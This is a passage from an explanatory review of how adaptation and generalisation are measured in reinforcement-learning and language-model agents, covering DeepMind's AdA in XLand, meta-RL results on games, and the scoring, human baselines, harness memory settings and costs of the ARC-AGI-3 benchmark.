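Improvement can also mislead unless it is reported alongside the first-episode score. An agent that goes from 0.1 to 0.5 improves as much as B but ends up worse than A, which never learns. An agent that starts at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05.

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* also separates adaptation speed from sample efficiency. Adaptation speed is the slope of the performance curve over learning steps, which in reinforcement learning are usually episodes. Sample efficiency relates performance to the amount of data. An agent that needs two episodes of 300 steps to reach a given score adapts faster than one that needs six episodes of 50 steps, but uses twice as much data.

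The gap between training and test performance can change as the agent adapts. If an agent scores 0.4 on both training and test tasks in its first episode, then 0.9 on the training tasks but only 0.5 on the test tasks in its last, the gap has grown from 0 to 0.4. The agent has learned a way of adapting that works mainly on familiar tasks, which is called meta-overfitting. Measuring the gap only in the first episode would miss this problem.

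*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "in-context improvement" for performance that rises with the amount of relevant history the agent can use. The term covers learning both within an episode and across episodes, so in-context improvement alone doesn't demonstrate few-shot adaptation.

### Choosing the test tasks

If a seed alone determines each level, researchers can choose only how many levels to use for training. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three options:

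| Training levels | What a good score on new levels shows |
|---|---|
| One | The agent can generalise from a single example |
| A small set | The agent learned more than how to play levels it could have memorised |
| All except a held-out sample | The agent does not depend on having seen the exact test levels |

Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that trains on one level, probably because this is so difficult. For the same reason, other benchmarks with a single training context usually change only the environment's appearance. Procgen's standard protocol trains agents on a small set of levels. Training on nearly all levels is a weaker test of generalisation, but Kirk and colleagues think it should still replace the traditional practice of testing agents in their training environment.

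Researchers learn little from seeds about why an agent fails, because a new level may have a longer route, a new arrangement of enemies or both. If they can control these features separately, they can test specific kinds of generalisation. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, some training tasks vary friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and the others vary gravity over the same range with friction fixed at 1.

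| Kind of test | Friction | Gravity | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.7 | 1 | At most the exact friction value |
| New combination | 0.5 | 0.9 | The pair of values |
| Extrapolation in one factor | 0.2 | 0.5 | Friction below the training range |
| Extrapolation in both factors | 1.1 | 1.5 | Both values above the training range |

An agent that interpolates well can fill small gaps between familiar tasks, but it may fail when friction and gravity are both low if it never trained on that combination. Success with new combinations shows that it can combine what it learned about each factor. Success at extrapolation shows that its behaviour works outside the range it trained on. How hard this is depends partly on how wide that range was.

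Kirk and colleagues expect extrapolation to be hardest for factors with no natural order, such as types of object. They see no reason why an agent trained by standard methods would handle entirely new values correctly without prior knowledge or a way to adapt. Hard splits between training and test tasks can therefore be useful for measuring few-shot adaptation, since an agent that solves the test tasks on first exposure has no room to improve.

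Varying one factor at a time can also help explain failures. *Before We Adapt* (2026) studies agents that learn a model of their environment and reuse it as conditions change. It varies the physics and the form of the observations separately to find out which limits zero-shot reuse.

Meta-World can test adaptation to two kinds of new task. In its ML1 tests, the agent trains on one manipulation skill, such as opening a drawer, and then faces new variations of it. ML10 and ML45 also include skills that never appeared in training. *METTA* (2026) plots success separately for new variations of trained skills and for new skills. This separation matters because an agent can succeed at one and fail at the other. Grigsby and colleagues' MetaBFM agent performed almost perfectly in six ML1 tests but failed on the five new skills in ML45.

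### AdA

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind, 2023) measured both abilities in one agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent). AdA trained in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world.

Each task in XLand 2.0 combines a landscape, a goal and a set of rules for how objects transform one another. The goal might be to hold a black cube. Under one rule, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube and a new black cube. The environment can hide an entire rule, one of the objects in it, or the condition that triggers it. Some rules destroy objects the agent needs. Over $10^{40}$ tasks are possible.

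AdA receives first-person observations and always gets an encoding of the goal, along with its previous action and reward, any visible rules and the number of attempts remaining. Its weights stay fixed during testing, but its memory persists across resets within a task. Each reset restores the same starting state except for the direction AdA faces, so AdA can improve by remembering where things are as well as by discovering hidden rules.

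The main single-player version of AdA had 353 million parameters. It trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, with one to six attempts per task. An automatic curriculum favoured tasks in which AdA still predicted its future reward poorly in the last attempt. Training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips, including a week for the smaller "teacher" network that AdA imitated at first.

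The team tested AdA on 1,000 automatically generated tasks and 30 hand-written ones for a single player. They ran separate tests with 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 attempts and counted only the reward from the last attempt. AdA had never trained with as many as 8 attempts.

Agents in XLand earn reward for every moment the goal is met, so the maximum reward differs between tasks. To make scores comparable, the team trained a copy of AdA further on the test tasks and recorded the best last-attempt reward it achieved in each. AdA's score is its reward divided by this figure. A score of 1 means AdA did as well as the copy trained on the test tasks, and scores above 1 are possible.

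With a single attempt, AdA matched an agent that had trained only on single attempts. With more attempts, it improved on over 80% of the 1,000 tasks, and the gain was especially large from one attempt to two. Learning to adapt therefore did not measurably reduce AdA's zero-shot performance, unlike in the MAML example, where the initial policy did badly before its update. This is probably because AdA's training included lifetimes of one attempt and its input included the number of attempts, so it could learn to explore less when it had only one.

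One hand-written task illustrates how AdA improved. The goal is to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, while another destroys objects needed to make it. With one or two attempts, AdA tried different combinations and sometimes destroyed the objects it needed. With more attempts, it solved the task more often and more quickly. With eight attempts, its score on the last one was close to that of the copy trained on the test tasks.

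The team also recruited 100 people to play the 30 hand-written tasks, after 23 practice tasks. Researchers can clear AdA's memory between tests but not a person's, so each person played each task with only one number of attempts, from one to eight. This produced about 19 results for each combination of task and number of attempts. Both people and AdA improved with more attempts, and AdA improved at least as steeply, especially over the first few.

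This comparison has limits. Some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The team also chose its best agent's training settings based on performance on the hand-written tasks, so AdA's results on them may be slightly too high even though it never trained on them. The 1,000 generated tasks avoid this problem. People could also solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand.

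AdA's score rose more steeply with model size and memory length when it had more attempts. The team varied the transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters and its effective memory from 600 to 4,200 steps. Extending the memory from 1,800 to 4,200 steps helped even though five attempts last at most 1,500 steps. The team's explanation is that a transformer can use information stored in its memory more easily than the traces that older information leaves there. A plain recurrent network did not adapt in these tasks.

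Training with at most six attempts also limited how long AdA kept improving, with no gains beyond 13 attempts. Training with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory let it keep adapting for more than 30 minutes. Each of these comparisons used one training run per setting, because the team had seen little variation between runs.

### Open successors

The original XLand is not open source, and few university laboratories can afford five weeks of training at that scale. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) introduced an open-source alternative that uses similar rules in a simple grid world. Thousands of copies can run at once on a single graphics processor.

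*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this grid world in a stricter setting than AdA's. The agent receives neither the goal nor the rules, sees only a small area in front of it, and gets a single reward at the end if it meets the goal. Its first-episode score is not comparable with AdA's because it has to find out what the goal is as well as how to reach it, whereas AdA already knows the goal. The simulator can calculate the exact sequence of steps that solves each task, which researchers could use to see where an agent went wrong.

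Other recent work measures adaptation in language model agents. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to use up to three attempts at a task. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and it can use this reflection and a record of its earlier attempts when it tries again. They compared this meta-RL method with GiGPO, the strongest of the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms they tested. Both methods trained on the same number of attempts per update, but meta-RL took about twice as long because its attempts had to run in sequence.

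The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent solved within one, two or three attempts. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, MineSweeper involves finding hidden mines, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

| Environment | Training | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary RL | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Meta-RL | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary RL | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
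| MineSweeper | Meta-RL | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Ordinary RL | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | Meta-RL | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, these results resemble those of agents A and B. Ordinary training did better on the first attempt, but meta-RL overtook it by the second. In Sokoban, meta-RL was slightly ahead from the start. The player can see the whole board, so spending the first attempt gathering information is less useful.

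Jiang and colleagues also tested generalisation to new kinds of household task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. They trained agents on four kinds, such as heating or cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, and held out two. On the held-out tasks that involved cooling an object, meta-RL succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL. On those that involved finding and placing two objects, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%.

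*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter split between training and test games and reported success separately for each episode. The researchers used their method, ORBIT, to train a model on five games, including Wordle, Blackjack and Minesweeper, and tested it on two others, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The model played three episodes in each of 256 versions of each test game, with its weights fixed and the full transcript carried over between episodes. An otherwise similar baseline was trained on the same five games but rewarded for success in a single episode.

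| Success in the third episode | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22% | 27% |
| Single-episode training | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate rose with each episode in both games. The single-episode baseline did somewhat better than the original model early on, but then levelled off or got worse. In Mastermind, it finished below the original model. Experience with several games was therefore not enough to teach the model to use its earlier episodes.

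As with AdA, larger models gained most in later episodes. As the model grew from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, third-episode success rose the most, while first-episode success rose only modestly and in some cases fell for the largest model. This may be because larger models explored more at first. But for this comparison, Lin and colleagues reported the version of each model with the best third-episode success during training, which favoured late improvement.

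### Confounds and controls

An agent may learn a great deal during its first episode. The eight-box room, where the agent can open three boxes per episode, shows how to separate this learning from learning across episodes. The table gives the probability of finding the reward in each episode.

| Memory | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| Kept within an episode, wiped at each reset | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
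| Kept for the whole lifetime | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |

The difference between the first two rows comes from learning within an episode, and that between the last two from carrying information across resets, which is few-shot adaptation. For an agent whose weights change, the equivalent control is to restore the original weights after each episode.

Wiping memory has to return the agent to the state it would have at the start of a lifetime. Blanking memory throughout an episode, as in the VLRLA robot experiments, can also disrupt other abilities. Researchers can also replace the agent's history with one of equal length from a different task. If the agent still improves as much, it is probably becoming familiar with the controls or the test format rather than learning about the task.

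Repeated attempts also give an agent more chances to be lucky. In the MineSweeper results, the meta-RL agent solved 44.1% of boards on its first attempt. If it had the same 44.1% chance on every attempt at every board and learned nothing, it would solve

$$1 - (1-0.441)^3 \approx 82.5\%$$

of them within three attempts. This is more than the 74.4% it actually achieved. Real boards vary in difficulty, so failing once makes another failure more likely, but the calculation shows that a rising total is not enough to prove learning. Ordinary RL may gain so little from extra attempts partly because it makes the agent more likely to repeat itself. Jiang and colleagues found that their meta-RL agent's attempts were more varied, which gives luck more opportunity to help.

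Their tests of different memories provide better evidence. In Sokoban, agents that kept only their written reflections solved 56.4% of the puzzles within three attempts, compared with 34.8% for those that kept only records of what they had done. The content of the memory clearly affects the result, although each version was trained separately. The most direct control would be to give the same trained agent three attempts, wiping its memory between them. The difference between its success rates with and without memory would show how much it learns from earlier attempts.

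Lin and colleagues reported success in each episode, which removes the advantage of counting any success among several attempts. Chance still affects the individual figures. With 256 versions of the maze, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. ORBIT's 10-point lead over single-episode training in the maze is therefore much less certain than its 38-point lead in Mastermind.

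Test tasks may also overlap with training. The DeepMind team's 1,000 generated test tasks used new landscapes and excluded every combination of goal and rules that appeared in training, but a test game could still differ from a training game only in the colour of one object. Lin and colleagues avoided testing on variants of their training games, such as Minesweeper on a larger board, because success on these tends to saturate quickly and is hard to distinguish from memorisation. However, their model's earlier training data probably included text about Mastermind, so it may have already learned good strategies for the game, though not the hidden code in each test. Newly invented games, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, reduce this problem.

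Information from the test tasks can influence an agent that never trains on them if researchers use test results to choose settings or the best version of a model. Researchers can prevent this by using one set of tasks for training, another for making these choices and a third for the final test.

A generalisation gap of zero may mean that the agent is equally bad everywhere. A random policy, for example, usually has almost no gap. Kirk and colleagues recommend using test performance as the main measure and the gap only as a supplement. The gap also depends on how hard the training and test tasks are. Suppose an agent scores 0.5 on both sets, but the best achievable score is 0.6 on the training tasks and 1 on the test tasks. The gap is zero, although the agent falls short of the best score by 0.1 in training and by 0.5 in testing. Running a random policy and a strong reference agent on both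 sets would reveal the difference in difficulty.

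## Language-model agents in games they have not seen

ARC-AGI-3, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, is a set of puzzle games that tests how well AI agents work out unfamiliar rules. Most of the agents that play it are language models, which read each screen as text and reply with a move. Their weights usually stay fixed during a game, as in RL², so they can retain what they learn about the game only in their context or in saved files.

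ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that designers made each game by hand and that players get no instructions, rules or stated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

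Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. These 110 games are harder than the public ones and have largely different mechanics, so they are new in a stronger sense than Procgen's test levels, which come from the same generator as the training levels.

### First exposure and adaptation in one playthrough

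Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, while later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. For example, the player might learn in one level that a switch rotates a block, then face three switches and several blocks in a later one. The player can then apply a known rule to a new layout.

A single playthrough therefore mixes first exposure with adaptation. If the whole game counts as one episode, everything the agent learns in it contributes to zero-shot generalisation. The game can also be treated as a lifetime in which each level is another attempt at the same hidden rules, so that better play in later levels is a form of few-shot adaptation. This is only a loose match because the levels differ and get harder. An agent may need more actions in level 5 than in level 1 even though it has learned a great deal, so each level needs its own performance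 standard.

### The action-efficiency score

The foundation compares the number of actions an agent takes to complete a level, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$. The level's score is the square of the ratio:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2 .$$

| Actions compared with the human baseline | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| the same number | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| twice as many | 25% |
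| 5 times as many | 4% |
| 10 times as many | 1% |

Squaring penalises agents that try moves blindly until something works. The last row illustrates the formula, but in official tests of frontier models the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human action count for a level.

An agent that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% for a level, according to the paper's text. (The paper's formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%.) The extra credit can make up for a slow level elsewhere in the game. However, the score for the whole game can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed, where level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. The effect of these weights is large even in a game with only six levels:

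| Performance in a six-level game | Score for the game |
|---|---|
| matches the baseline in every level | 100% |
| takes twice as many actions in level 1 only | 96% |
| takes twice as many actions in every level except level 1 | 29% |
| matches the baseline in level 1 and completes no others | 5% |

The score therefore gives little information about how an agent handles the first level of a new game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the weights reward agents for generalising mechanics from earlier levels.

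The weights also make early exploration worthwhile. Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions in each of six levels. If an agent spends 10 extra actions in level 1 testing how the game works, it loses about 4 percentage points. If what it learns lets it complete each later level in 10 actions instead of 12, it gains about 29 points. Models cannot plan around this trade-off directly because they are not given the foundation's scoring rule.

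### The dispute over the human baseline

The foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco, usually 10 to 15 per game. They played each game only once, though they could restart a level. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best result among ten first-time players.

In a forum post, the critic momom2 called the contrast between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measures to produce a striking result. The critic argued that the scoring guaranteed high human scores, penalised any performance below the baseline, and hid any performance above it.

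On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed two scoring rules for ARC-AGI-3 (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). The baseline for each level became the median player instead of the second-best, and the limit on a level's score rose from 100% to 115%. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the best possible result unreachable. Under the old limit, someone could also beat the baseline by a wide margin in every level but one and still score less than 100%. The changes raised scores for both people and AI by only about half a percentage point.

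The median covers only players who completed the level. When their number is even, the foundation uses the slower of the two middle players. If only two or three people complete a level, the new rule selects the second-best player, as the old one did. This applies to the final level in five of the 25 public games.

When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people completed each one. Only 145 of 342 human playthroughs (42%) of the public games reached the end, and OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on these games. A model that scores 100% has therefore matched the typical successful player in each level, a higher standard than matching the typical player.

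### From below 1% to 100%

The four frontier models that the foundation tested at launch all scored below 1%. Their successors did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Scores rose quickly from July 2026.

The scores in the table are all for the semi-private games and come from three sources. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores up to late November, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers the September tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

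| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

With a provider adapter, the four newest models all score at least 97.5%, so the benchmark can barely distinguish them. In the standard set-up, their scores still differ widely and a different model leads.

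### What each set-up lets a model remember

A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It passes the screen to the model and the model's move to the game, and it determines which parts of the history the model receives before its next move.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the foundation's official harness handled memory in July. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned privately about the game before each move, and the harness then discarded this reasoning. The model could still see its earlier moves and the brief notes that went with them, but it had to interpret the game again before the next move.

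When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens. One level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions. By the end of a level, a model could therefore no longer have the start of that level in its record, or any of the earlier levels.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and it used compaction, in which the model continues from a summary when the conversation becomes too long, instead of deleting old messages. The foundation's provider adapter uses the same features for OpenAI's models.

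| Information from earlier in the game | Official harness in July | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | discarded after every move | kept, then summarised |
| Notes in the model's replies | kept until they became too old | kept, then summarised |
| Screens and moves | kept until they became too old | kept, then summarised |

On the public games, the new settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model generated one-sixth as much text. The model spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI did not report separate scores for the two changes, so their individual contributions are unclear.

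François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, acknowledged that using different settings for different providers raises "a potential parity issue". The Decoder reported that he considered this acceptable if reports clearly gave the settings and the cost. The ARC Prize Foundation now publishes results for both a standard harness and provider adapters. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward notes that the model selects, while a provider adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it.

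The foundation is more wary of harnesses that people design around particular games. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but left it at 0% on another. Part of the skill in such a harness comes from its designers and may not carry over to a new game.

### Memory and skill

The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies. The table shows each run's score and total cost.

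| Reasoning effort | Score, standard set-up | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard set-up | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

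The adapter improved the score at every level of effort. With the same weights and the same games, GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules when it had better access to its earlier work, so its low scores in the standard set-up do not mean that it lacked this ability. The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the adapter, but made a difference of up to 45 points in the standard set-up. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct more before each move.

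Retained reasoning probably explains only part of the gain. With effort set to "none", there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of the gain at this setting presumably came from how the adapter handles the rest of the history. In the standard set-up, "none" scored higher than "low", perhaps because a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its reasoning into its replies, which remain in its history.

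Better memory alone does not explain the progress since July either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, even with retained reasoning and compaction, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the harder semi-private games with only the standard set-up. The newer model must therefore be better at something else, such as exploring, inferring rules, planning or writing useful notes. For its notes, GPT-6 Astra developed a compact notation to record the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the next steps in a plan.

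The July harness discarded reasoning after every move, which could hinder an agent in the middle of level 1 as well as between levels, so the difference between the set-ups does not measure few-shot adaptation. A more informative test would wipe the agent's memory only between levels and measure how much worse it did in the later ones. Scores for level 1 alone would better measure skill on first exposure, although that level is deliberately easy.

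A high score also does not show how familiar the model already was with this type of game. The foundation suspects that AI models were trained heavily on material resembling its earlier benchmarks. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour names for ARC-AGI's number codes although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. The private ARC-AGI-3 games make memorising solutions much harder, but practice on similar games could still teach a model what kinds of rule to expect. The model would still be generalising to an unseen game, but with help from similar training tasks.

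### Learning through notes and scripts

The foundation's 2026 competition required agents to run without internet access on one graphics card for at most nine hours. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. To make the model fit, Frieder removed some components and stored others at three bits per weight.

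The agent learns a game by running small experiments. It forms a hypothesis about a rule, tests it with a short series of actions and records the result in a file. If it suspected that clicking a red cell rotates a shape, for example, it could click the cell and check whether the shape turned. Its files contain three kinds of information:

- rules that the tests have confirmed
- hypotheses that the tests have ruled out
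- scripts that it can use again

These files remain available when the model's context fills up and a new one begins. The list of rejected hypotheses has the same purpose as remembering which boxes were empty in the eight-box room. A script can save even more effort, because the agent doesn't have to repeat the same calculation at every move.

The system does not train any weights on the test games, and it has no separate learned exploration policy. One submission did switch to a different set of weights after six hours, but these had been trained by reinforcement learning on recordings of the agent's earlier runs, so the switch did not depend on anything the agent had discovered in the test games.

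Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than a single component. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%. That score does not necessarily mean its system is weaker than Frieder's, because the public leaderboard and the final ranking may use different games.

A method like this works only if the agent tests its ideas. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) studied a compressed version of the same Qwen model in another harness and found that it stated rules without testing them. Completing a level does not prove that the agent has understood it, because several explanations may fit what happened, and a wrong one may fail only in a later level. But testing uses actions, computation and context, so a harness that makes the agent check more does not always help it complete more levels.

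Saved scripts can also become misleading. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) followed the notes and scripts that an agent wrote when run with three different language models. The agent reused its scripts within a task but abandoned most of them between tasks, keeping general rules and dropping details specific to a level. Its most harmful mistake was to carry over a fixed value that no longer applied, as could happen with a coordinate after the layout changes. The agent learned to replace such values with parameters it could set for each task.

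Learning within a game does not necessarily help in the next one. *Continual-ARC* (2026) had Kimi K3.1 Pro play a series of tasks and compared agents that kept their experience with otherwise identical agents whose memory was wiped. On ARC-AGI-3, the most successful memory method cut spending by 13% on a test with familiar tasks but produced no measurable saving on held-out ones. Each method was tested on the series only once, so a small benefit may have gone undetected. The agents' notes may have been too specific, or the games may have had too little in common.

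### Actions and computing cost

With the provider adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline in 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. The foundation had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it succeeded, which is still true of brute-force methods.

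The action count does not include reasoning, running code or any other work that leaves the game unchanged. An agent can therefore write its own copy of the rules and search through thousands of possible moves before making one that counts. In tests with a sandbox for running code, GPT-6 Astra did this in tu93, a public maze-like game. It wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to fight guards and predict the movements of patrols, and another to check its predictions against the real game. The human testers had no such tools. A low action count shows that an agent needed little experience of the game, but the agent may still have done a lot of work outside it.

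*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) shows how much such tools can help. Its agent also builds a model of the game in code, and must predict the result of each batch of actions before submitting the batch. The three results below are for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games.

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's agent | 85.1% |

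NVIDIA's agent scored more than twice as high as OpenAI had by improving memory alone, but their budgets differed, so the comparison is only approximate.

People cost much less per game than GPT-6 Astra. The model's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. NVIDIA's agent cost $13.28 per game, about the same as a tester, but it played the easier public games.

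Better memory cut the time of the adapter runs to roughly a quarter of that of the standard runs, and about halved token use on the games that both set-ups solved. In the standard set-up, reasoning with maximum effort at each move cost about half as much as no reasoning and scored 27.5 points higher, probably because the model wasted fewer moves.

The competition's hardware and time limits allow much less computation. If an agent has to play 55 games in nine hours on one graphics card, it has about 10 minutes of the card's time for each game. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.
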